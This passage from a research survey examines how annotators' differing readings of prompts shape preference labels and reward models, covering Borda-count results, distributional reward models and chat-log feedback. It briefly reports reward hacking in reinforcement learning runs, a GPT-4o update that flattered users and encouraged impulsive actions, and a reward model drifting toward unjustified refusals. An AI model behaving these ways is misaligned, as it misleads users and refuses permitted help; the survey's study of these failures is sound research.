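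Annotators can also learn a narrow interpretation from examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar and colleagues studied 14 language-understanding datasets and found that the examples in the instructions often followed particular patterns, which crowdworkers reproduced in the items they wrote. They were writing test items rather than choosing between responses, so the finding applies to preference labels only by analogy. An annotator who sees only polite emails as examples of good writing might similarly come to expect politeness in every email.

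A checklist can change how annotators judge a response. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers check responses for listed errors before giving an overall score, while another group gave only an overall score. The first group's scores were more closely related to almost every error on the list. The list included formatting and relevance, so the first group may have valued those qualities more than they otherwise would.

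The order of the models changed slightly too. Without the checklist, Falcon 40B had the highest average score (3.79), followed by MPT 30B (3.76). With the checklist, MPT led 3.77 to 3.66. Falcon's responses had more relevance and formatting errors, which may explain its lower score, though differences this small could also be due to chance. The result supports the concern about Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, in which only the judges who received context had a checklist.

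Even a change in the annotation interface can affect agreement. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), six trained annotators who had used the same interface for six months tried a new one, designed with their help, that could highlight matching words in a document and its summaries. Their average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46.

The new form also asked annotators to rank the best summaries, while the old one asked them only to pick the best. The harder task and unfamiliar interface could explain the drop in agreement, and kappa had risen to 0.52 by the last 100 annotations. Shared habits may have produced some of the agreement under the old interface, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of practice.

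Annotators can follow a standard the researchers didn't intend. In OpenAI's first project on summaries, in 2019, labellers gave high scores to a model that mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. The researchers suspected that labellers were relying on simple rules of thumb. Copied sentences are easy to check against the source, but they don't necessarily make a good summary.

For the next project, in 2020, the researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave labellers regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. The closer contact probably helped labellers judge summaries as the researchers did, although other parts of the project had also changed. The researchers' idea of a good summary could still differ from what readers needed.

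Gooding and colleagues report that the 2020 researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement reached 95% when people discussed them. Discussion can correct a careless mistake, but it can also persuade someone to give up a correct reading. It did not make Chu and colleagues' outside judges more accurate.

Annotators who work under the same conditions may also make the same mistakes without conferring. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that such conditions can push their judgements in the same direction, so checks based on agreement won't remove the bias. For example, if a tight deadline makes everyone skim, they may all choose the response with the clearest headings.

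Anthropic's experience suggests that agreement with researchers isn't always a useful target. Gooding and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers agreed poorly with their crowdworkers on average, but found that this agreement was not a good guide to the overall quality of the conversations. A crowdworker who wrote the messages could know what they meant better than a researcher who read them later.

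## What does a reward model learn from labels given under different readings?

When annotators read a prompt differently, a reward model trained on their pooled labels learns how often they chose each response, but not why. It can therefore score a response that many users would find useless above one that would suit almost everyone. In tests, reward models also favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Newer models estimate how much opinions of a response vary, but they can't identify which reading a particular user has.

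### Scores that count wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Their examples include the annotator's identity, the standard the annotator applied and random error. An annotator's reading of the prompt is hidden context too. They prove that a standard reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure borrowed from voting:

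`Borda count of A = average, over the other responses, of the share of annotators who prefer A`

With only two responses, the one most annotators prefer ranks first, but with three or more, the count can produce odd results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of annotators think the user who wrote the PostgreSQL prompt wants a character to talk to, and 40% think the user wants a command line. Response A is the talking character and Response B is the command line. Response C is a command line that greets the user in character, which is acceptable under both readings.

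| Response | Value if the user wants a character | Value if the user wants a command line | Average share of comparisons won | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The first group ranks the responses A, C, B and the second ranks them B, C, A. A therefore beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, and C beats B with 60%. A fitted reward model would give A a score of about 0.27, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.27. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model towards A, even though C has the highest average value and A is worthless to anyone who wants a command line.

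The result is worse if the annotators' readings are also biased. If only 40% of prompt authors want a character, A is worth 0.4 to them on average. C is still worth 0.8, because its value doesn't depend on how many people hold each reading.

### Why the scores follow the count

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. If the model predicts fewer wins for a response than it actually had, raising the response's score makes the data more probable. If the model predicts too many, lowering the score does. At the best fit, the two totals therefore match for every response a:

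`Σ_c logistic(r_a − r_c) = Σ_c P(a over c)`

Both sums run over all the responses, and a response compared with itself counts as half a win. The left side is the same increasing function of r_a for every response, so a response with more actual wins on the right side must have a higher score.

The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited data, that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, and that the model can give each response any score. Without a penalty on large scores, a best fit may not exist, for example if one response always wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that adding such a penalty leaves the ranking unchanged. Real preference data are much sparser than the proof assumes, so a real reward model may depart from this ideal fit. For example, if a prompt has only two responses in the data, the model has to estimate the score of any third response from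 what it has learned about other prompts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on an artificial problem in which the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number. Each higher option had an equal chance of being worth double its number or nothing, so the average value was highest at 1. The Borda count was highest just below 0.8, because the options above 0.8 lost half their comparisons with those below it. The scores the model learned closely followed the Borda count.

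The count ranks the safe option higher in that problem and the risky one higher in the PostgreSQL example. It doesn't consistently rank either kind higher because it doesn't measure how much better the winner of each comparison is.

The ranking also depends on which responses are available for comparison. Suppose the developer adds D, a slightly worse version of C. Everyone prefers C to D, so C's average share rises to 0.67 while A's stays at 0.6. C is now first, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, and A still beats each of the others with 60% of the votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of links between machine learning and voting theory, notes that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head. It also mentions that Dai and Fleisig object to comparing reward models with elections, because an election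 has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous range of responses and the model itself changes as developers collect data.

### What comparisons can't show

C is the best response in the example only because it is worth 0.8 under both readings. If it were worth 0.3 under both, A would have the highest average value, but annotators would still rank the three responses the same way, so the labels can't distinguish the two cases.

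Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by their average value from comparisons alone, however many it has. Their proof uses two situations in which response A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the rest, so its average value is 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Half of the people prefer B in both situations, so the comparisons are identical, but B has the higher average in the first and A has the higher average in the second.

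They also show that the problem disappears when hidden context changes each response's value by a random amount, drawn independently from the same distribution. Under mild conditions, the reward model then ranks responses by average value. Random slips may come close to meeting this requirement, but different readings don't. Switching from one reading to the other changes A's value by a full point and C's not at all, and it always makes B better when it makes A worse.

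The Borda count can also reward insincere votes. If the 40% who think the user wants a command line claimed to prefer C to B, C would win 70% of its comparisons on average and overtake A. These annotators would then get a response they value at 0.8 instead of one they consider worthless. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this a vulnerability, but annotators would have to know roughly how others vote to exploit it, so it is probably a minor concern when people are paid to judge strangers' prompts.

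### Two standards in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. At first, a reward model trained on both halves performed well. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the model could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. A reward model could presumably learn different readings in the same way if the prompts contained clues to which reading the annotators had used.

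To remove the clues, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Each pair had one safe response and one unsafe response.

| Labels used for training | Preferred the unsafe response | Matched human judgements of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
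| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label fell between the other two on both measures. Some of its errors may have come from the new labels, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the original human labels only 63% of the time when it used the same standard. The researchers note that annotators who interpret their instructions differently may also apply different standards without anyone recording it. Coyne warns that instructions can lead to this mixture when they leave the annotators' role open.

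### How strongly reward models take sides

A reward model in use has to score prompts and responses that no annotator has seen, so Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on new pairs of responses. They built the models from Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained them on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, some with one majority label per pair and others with every annotator's label. They then measured the average probability that each model assigned to the response it favoured in each new pair, where 50% would mean no preference.

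| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Contested | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels favoured one response as strongly in contested pairs as in pairs where annotators agreed. Training on all the labels lowered the model's confidence by roughly the same amount for both, so its confidence still didn't show which pairs were contested. On HelpSteer2, confidence was slightly lower for contested pairs, but the groups contained only 69 to 298 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

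These results are consistent with the theorem. A model that had learned the vote shares for these exact pairs would have been less confident about the contested ones. But to be less confident about a new contested pair, a model has to predict from the text that people will disagree. Contested pairs may also differ in obvious ways, such as length, that the model treats as signs of quality. The results cover disagreement from every cause, and only about a fifth of the contested pairs in these datasets involved an underspecified task.

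*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which studied how similar language models' answers to open-ended questions are, also found that reward models matched people's ratings less well where people disagreed. The rank correlation between reward model scores and people's average ratings was 0.33 across all examples, and ranged from 0.34 to around zero on different selections of the most contested ones. Part of any drop is probably unavoidable, since an average of conflicting ratings is a less stable target.

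### Giving each response a spread

Distributional reward models try to represent disagreement directly. Instead of giving a response one score, they predict a range of scores that people might give it. The version by Siththaranjan and colleagues predicts a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, so that

`P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))`

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If the two means are equal, the probability is 50%, whatever the spreads are.

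Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in value that this model could explain from the prompt and response in Anthropic's relabelled data. The share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined, which suggests that the combined data lacked information needed to explain the labels. The measure works better for comparing datasets than as an absolute test, because a second version of the model, which assigns probabilities to ten fixed scores, explained only 0.63 for helpfulness and 0.53 for harmlessness, even though each set of labels followed one standard.

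The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. When the researchers judged each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores instead of the mean, the first version rated the unsafe response higher in 20.3% of the jailbreak pairs, down from 30.5%. The second version did so in 13.4%, down from 32.1%. Accuracy on helpfulness dropped by two points in the first version and stayed the same in the second.

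Zhang and colleagues changed how such a model learns by training it to match the whole distribution of annotators' graded answers. They counted a difference in value of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant preference. When two responses have equal mean values and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts ties from 38% of annotators and significant preferences from 7% in each direction. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 31% significant preferences in each direction. Labels that record only a winner would split 50 to 50 in both cases, so the model couldn't learn the spread from them.

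The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to test whether the models could find contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small difference between the two responses' scores as the sign of a contested pair.

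| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| One score, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, as trained by Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, as trained by Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
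| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional models improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset with little or no loss of accuracy. But the ordinary models were slightly worse than chance, so even the improved models are fairly weak at detecting contested pairs. At an AUROC of 0.615, the model puts a contested pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order 38% of the time. A developer who used it to remove contested pairs would also remove many agreed ones.

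### Why mean and spread are hard to separate

Fang and colleagues explain why comparisons alone are a poor way to learn standard deviations. If a model doubles every mean and every standard deviation, its predictions stay the same, so the data can't determine the scale. That alone would be harmless, since the same responses would still have the largest standard deviations. The problem is worse for a single prompt with two responses, where one vote share has to determine two means and two standard deviations. If A gets 60% of the votes, its mean could be 0.36 higher with both standard deviations at 1, or 1.8 higher with both at 5.

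In practice, a model trained this way learned means and spreads that were strongly correlated, so its spreads added little information. To separate them, Fang and colleagues add two labels, which they call anchors, to each response. One records whether the response exceeds a low quality threshold and the other whether it exceeds a high one. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding the low threshold τ₁ and the high threshold τ₂, then

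`spread = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))`

`mean = τ₁ + spread × Φ⁻¹(q₁)`

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. Say the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people put a response above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, its mean is 0 and its spread is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2. The second response is more divisive.

In the main experiments, however, Fang and colleagues took the anchors from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from judgements by two DeepSeek language models, rather than from people. These sources gave each response an overall quality score, which the researchers turned into anchors by setting two cut-offs. Such anchors reflect another model's rating of a response's quality, not how many people would accept the response. In simulations, the researchers sampled the anchors from each response's true range of values, and the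 method recovered both the mean and the spread.

They trained models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, a dataset of varied preferences, and tested them on two reward model benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. These are some of the accuracy figures for models based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Training data | Benchmark | One score | Mean and spread | Mean and spread, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
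|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| PersonalLLM | PPE-P | 59.2% | 59.5% | 60.8% |

Fang and colleagues report improvements on all four datasets, with large gains on RewardBench. The gains on PPE-P are much smaller, and the version with anchors did slightly worse than the ordinary model when both were trained on MultiPref. The anchors also add knowledge from another strong model, which the ordinary models didn't have. Showing that the gains come from separating mean and spread would require giving the same extra quality labels to a model that predicts one score.

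The same experiments suggest a simpler improvement, which is to train on each response's share of the votes instead of the majority label. On PPE-P, the ordinary MultiPref model had a Brier score of 0.236 when trained on vote shares and 0.295 when trained on majority labels. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, so lower is better. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the majority-label model's score.

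### What a spread leaves out

A distributional model could learn that opinions of the talking PostgreSQL character vary a lot, but not whether they vary because people read the prompt differently, have different tastes or made mistakes. It also makes the same prediction for a user who wants a character and a user who wants a command line, since both type the same words. A context-aware model like those of Pitis and colleagues can make different predictions for these two users, but only if someone states or correctly guesses the context.

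Separate spreads for A and B also don't show that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces a model that predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, so it can represent one group giving high ratings and another giving low ones. This is closer to what happens when annotators read a prompt differently, but two peaks in the ratings don't show which group the current user would be in.

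A spread can still help a model avoid a bad guess. In the PostgreSQL example, A's standard deviation is 0.49 and C's is 0. If the model scored each response by its mean minus its standard deviation, A would get 0.11 and C would get 0.8. C would score higher than A even if it were worth only 0.5 under both readings, which is below A's mean of 0.6. Subtracting the standard deviation could also make responses bland when people disagree because of taste.

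The predicted spread also comes from annotators' labels, not from the people who write the prompts, so like agreement statistics, it can reflect interpretation variance but not interpretation bias.

### Judges that mark down questions

InstructGPT's evaluation guidelines counted a request for clarification as helpful when an instruction was too confusing, but language model judges appear to rate such requests less favorably. Zhang and colleagues used underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. A language model judge gave responses that covered several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, and responses that asked for clarification 6.94.

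They found a similar pattern among the 50 WildBench prompts they identified as most divisive. In six cases where the prompt was underspecified, one model asked the user to clarify, and it lost five of them. That sample is tiny, and the CocoNot comparison, though larger, doesn't hold everything else constant, because the clarifying responses may have been worse in other ways.

Some users would also prefer an immediate answer that covers both readings. Zhang and colleagues regard the two strategies as equally valid, but the people who wrote the prompts didn't judge the responses. Scoring a single response puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because the judge sees the delay but not the better answer that might have followed.

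Language model judges also often picked a winner in contested pairs in general. On MultiPref, a judge did so in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed. On HelpSteer2, it did so in 57.3% of contested pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones. Developers who compare models with such a judge may therefore penalise a model that answers according to the less common reading of a prompt. These judges are now dated, and newer ones may handle unclear prompts differently.

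### Does this reach the language model?

There is little evidence that these effects carry over to the trained language model. A few experiments show that how developers handle disagreement between annotators changes the resulting model, but none separates different readings of the prompt from other causes of disagreement.

Fang and colleagues used their MultiPref reward models to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning. When the reward model had learned from majority labels, or predicted a mean and spread without anchors, the language model improved at first and then quickly got worse. Training was more stable with anchors. The researchers attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce responses that score highly without being better.

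They also had reward models choose the best of several responses to each of 500 prompts. Models with anchors chose better responses, and penalising a wide spread improved their choices further. But a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, scored the responses in both experiments. If its scores favour responses that fit the usual annotators' reading of a prompt, a model that favours those responses will get better results too.

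Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model itself to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that DPO increased the difference between the two for majority preferences, while for minority preferences the difference stayed negative and fell further. Part of this may be unavoidable, because when two annotators choose opposite responses from the same pair, the model can't fit one label better without fitting the other worse. Still, ordinary training didn't settle on a middle position in those experiments.

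*RE-PO* (2025) tested a version of DPO that estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators is and adjusts the training accordingly. On AlpacaEval 2, which automatically compares a model's responses with another model's, this version raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 36.7% to 41.1% and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 28.8% to 31.8%.

Those gains could come from giving less weight to careless annotators. But the method treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability, so it may also give less weight to an annotator who consistently and correctly recognises a less common intent. AlpacaEval 2 can't rule this out, because the responses are judged by a language model rather than by the people who wrote the prompts.

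## Which changes to data collection help?

Developers can have prompt authors judge the responses, record what the authors wanted, train the model to ask clarifying questions, or change how they handle pairs on which annotators disagree. Some evidence supports each change, but the studies rarely measure whether the new labels better match what prompt authors wanted.

### Paying people to judge their own prompts

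Anthropic's crowdworkers and PRISM's participants judged responses to messages they had written themselves, so they didn't have to guess what a stranger meant. In Bing's data, typical crowd workers misjudged at least about a fifth of the pairs that searchers had labelled themselves, which gives a rough idea of how much having writers judge their own prompts could help. The drawback is that each prompt has only one qualified judge. If that person makes a mistake, a developer can ask them again later but can't outvote them with others who know what the prompt meant.

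Datasets of this kind often contain third-party labels too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. This overlap helps researchers study disagreement, but at most one of the people judging a set can have written its prompt.

A prompt written for pay also may not reflect a real need. Someone who asks for a packing list only because a study requires a conversation knows what they meant, but won't use the list and so won't find out whether it left out something important.

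People's reasons for writing affect their prompts even when nobody pays them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared two chat logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to test models, while WildChat comes from a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. The Chatbot Arena prompts were shorter, had more edge cases and badly defined tasks, and scored lower on a measure of prompt quality. Prompts written for pay may differ from everyday ones in similar ways, but this comparison didn't include any.

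Authors also can't choose a response they aren't offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed everyday prompts to 15,000 people in five countries and had them choose between responses that expressed different values. They then collected responses to the same prompts from 21 language models. In English, the models' responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60–80% of cases, four responses from the same model included none that emphasised tradition, or none that emphasised economic and physical security.

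In one study, a single model wrote four responses at once, with an instruction to represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one about security from 30% to 53%. Models trained on these sets learned preferences for such responses better than models trained on responses from 21 different models.

The same method could help with underspecified prompts, although the researchers tested it on differences in values rather than in how people interpret a prompt. If both responses to the PostgreSQL prompt are talking characters, the prompt's author can't show a preference for a command line by choosing between them. A developer could have a model write one response for each plausible interpretation, which would cost little. Outside annotators would then probably disagree more often, because more of their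 choices would depend on how they interpreted the prompt.

### Taking feedback from users' logs

Chat logs contain prompts from people who wanted an answer, and sometimes their reactions to it. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used WildChat logs to train a reward model without hiring annotators. A language model read the user's next message after each response and sorted it into one of five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Discarding the neutral messages left about 186,000 labelled responses.

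In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no explicit opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. To get more positive examples, Peng and colleagues counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement. But Liu and colleagues count a request for information missing from the previous response as negative feedback, so the two studies could give the same message opposite labels.

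Using feedback from chat logs still requires guessing what the user meant, but in their next message rather than in the prompt. That message often reveals more, but it can still be hard to interpret. When two of the researchers in Liu and colleagues' study labelled the same conversations, their agreement had a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its type. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

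Despite this noise, the larger WildReward model performed about as well as conventional reward models. It matched human preferences 62.5% of the time on one benchmark, where eight conventional models scored between 59.2% and 64.6%. On a test of resistance to misleading style, it scored 69.7%, compared with at most 62.8% for the others. On RewardBench, it beat only one of the eight. WildReward also started from a newer language model than most of its competitors, so its scores can't be attributed to the logs alone.

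Peng and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size, one drawn from ten times as many users as the other. The set with more users consistently produced the better reward model. More users may bring a wider range of intents, but they also bring a wider range of topics, which alone could explain the result.

Users sometimes object to responses that developers want to reward, such as a refusal to help with something dangerous. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the final dataset. For the smaller WildReward model, this step raised accuracy on prompts that called for a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it lowered accuracy on harmless prompts that called for a normal answer from 97.0% to 72.0%, because the model became more likely to prefer unjustified refusals.

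### Using what the user said next

A complaint can reveal what the prompt left out. If a user asks for a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis, the second message states part of the original intent. Liu and colleagues tested whether this information improves training. They took responses that had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either from the original message alone or with the feedback in view. They then trained two small language models on the new responses and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and WildBench:

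| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, message alone | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, message alone | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the feedback helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench but hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's prompts are clearer and more detailed, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow such prompts less closely. This seems plausible, because the training teaches a model to answer the first message as if it knew what one user would say next, and another user who sends the same message may want something else.

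A reward model also compared the two kinds of new response. It preferred the response written with the feedback in 19% of cases when given only the original message, and in 48% when given the feedback too. Much of the preference against these responses therefore came from missing information about what the user asked for next. An annotator who sees only the first message may have the same problem.

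Users can also reveal preferences without writing anything. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 crowd workers as they read responses to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. However, 55% is close to chance, and many users would presumably refuse to let a chatbot watch their eyes. Users may also linger on a passage because it interests them or because it confuses them.

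### When users like the wrong response

A prompt author's rating can accurately reflect what they liked and still be a poor guide for training. Liu and colleagues found that messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

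OpenAI says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and says only that each "may have played a part". It doesn't report how the model behaved without the new feedback signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

The episode also shows a problem with testing on the same kind of feedback used in training. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users, and the results looked good. Those tests included thumbs ratings and preferences between responses, so a model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too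 much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Users may find some problems hard to notice. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts by people who wanted to vent or get advice. They distinguished comforting someone from endorsing that person's view of what happened or who was to blame. Playing either a friend or a therapist made the model more comforting, but it endorsed the poster's view more often as a friend.

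The researchers then had 94 US adults rate a sample of 90 replies, with about three people rating each reply. Two clinically trained annotators had independently coded 60 of these replies. By majority vote, the ordinary raters identified 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained annotators had found (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). Average helpfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 were nearly the same for the friend (2.87), the therapist (2.78) and the model without a role (2.73).

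These raters were judging replies to other people's posts, so the study doesn't directly show what the posters would have noticed. A poster in the middle of an argument might be even less likely to notice that a reply takes their side too readily, but might also know that the endorsement is justified. The trained annotators also had trouble judging endorsement, with a kappa of only 0.40. Endorsement differed between the two roles by only about 0.3 standard deviations in the full dataset, so similar helpfulness ratings don't prove that raters missed the difference.

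Developers can ask prompt authors whether a response gave them what they wanted, and ask specialists whether it was accurate or safe. This costs more than collecting a single rating, and developers still have to decide what to do when the answers conflict.

### Writing the intent down

When the prompt's author isn't available, annotators can write down, before seeing the responses, what they think the author wanted. Developers could then estimate separately how often annotators choose each interpretation and which response they prefer under it.

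This would allow them to correct for interpretation bias. In the earlier PostgreSQL example with occasional mistakes, 66% of labels favoured the character because 70% of annotators had that reading. If only 40% of authors want a character, developers can reweight the labels to match:

`share after reweighting to match authors = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%`

The correction reverses the majority without any new preference labels, but it requires an estimate of what prompt authors want. Measuring a 40% share to within 10 percentage points would require about 92 authors to state their intent. Few prompts occur 92 times in a log, so developers would have to group similar prompts and assume that their authors have similar intents.

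Ferrao and colleagues' AIMS data provide the most direct evidence that written intents can improve training, although the team trained safety classifiers rather than preference reward models. Adding the intents to the training data raised a classifier's average F1 by about 0.01. In a second method, the team sampled several possible intents from the classifier and had it predict a harm label for each, then trained it to prefer the human-written intent and label over alternatives with the wrong label, or with the right label but an inaccurate intent. This also improved on ordinary training.

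The researchers' best average result came from training a classifier with reinforcement learning that rewarded it both for choosing the right label and for describing the intent as the annotators had. Another language model judged whether the two descriptions matched, and it agreed with a domain expert on 74 of 100 examples. The annotators had inferred the intents themselves, so if they shared a misreading, the classifier would have been rewarded for repeating it.

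Giving annotators a description of the user means they have to guess less, but it barely raised agreement among the human judges in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment. Itzhak and colleagues' students agreed closely on the original prompts when they saw a user profile, but their task was easier because they had to judge how well each response suited the user, not whether it was correct. A developer who also wants correct answers would need to ask about correctness separately.

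Developers can also give annotators a rubric, a written list of what to look for. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people used one to decide whether model responses showed particular kinds of undesirable behaviour. They agreed with a language model judge 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, and about as closely with each other. No comparison group worked without the rubric, so the figures don't measure how much it helped.

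A rubric doesn't guarantee agreement either. The ordinary raters in Chi and colleagues' study had a rubric covering nine kinds of behaviour, but their reliability for endorsement was 0.08, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent ratings. A rubric lists the qualities to judge, but it doesn't show what the prompt's author wanted unless someone who knows the intent writes it for that prompt.

### Training the model to ask

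A model can ask the user what they meant instead of guessing. Once the user answers, the intent is part of the conversation, and an outside annotator has much less to infer. But a judge who sees only the question can't take this benefit into account. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) therefore judge a question by the answers it later makes possible.

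The comparison can be written as

`value of asking = Σ_z p(z|x) · value of the best answer for intent z − cost of the delay`

`value of answering now = highest value, over all answers a, of Σ_z p(z|x) · value of a for intent z`

Suppose 40% of the people who send the PostgreSQL prompt want a character and 60% want a command line, and that each would value the matching response at 1 and the other at 0. The best immediate answer is the command line, with an average value of 0.6. Asking which one the user wants leads to an answer worth 1 to everyone, so it is better if the delay reduces that value by less than 0.4. If the model can write the hybrid response, worth 0.8 to both groups, asking is better only if the delay reduces the value by less than 0.2. Whether the model should ask therefore depends on the available answers as well as on how unclear the prompt is.

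In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained models to ask such questions. They started with about 100,000 queries to a commercial assistant, kept 4,930 that contained enough information to answer, and made two vaguer versions of each. For example, one query asked for a summary of an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The first vaguer version left out the word "summarize", and the second was "Help me work on this article".

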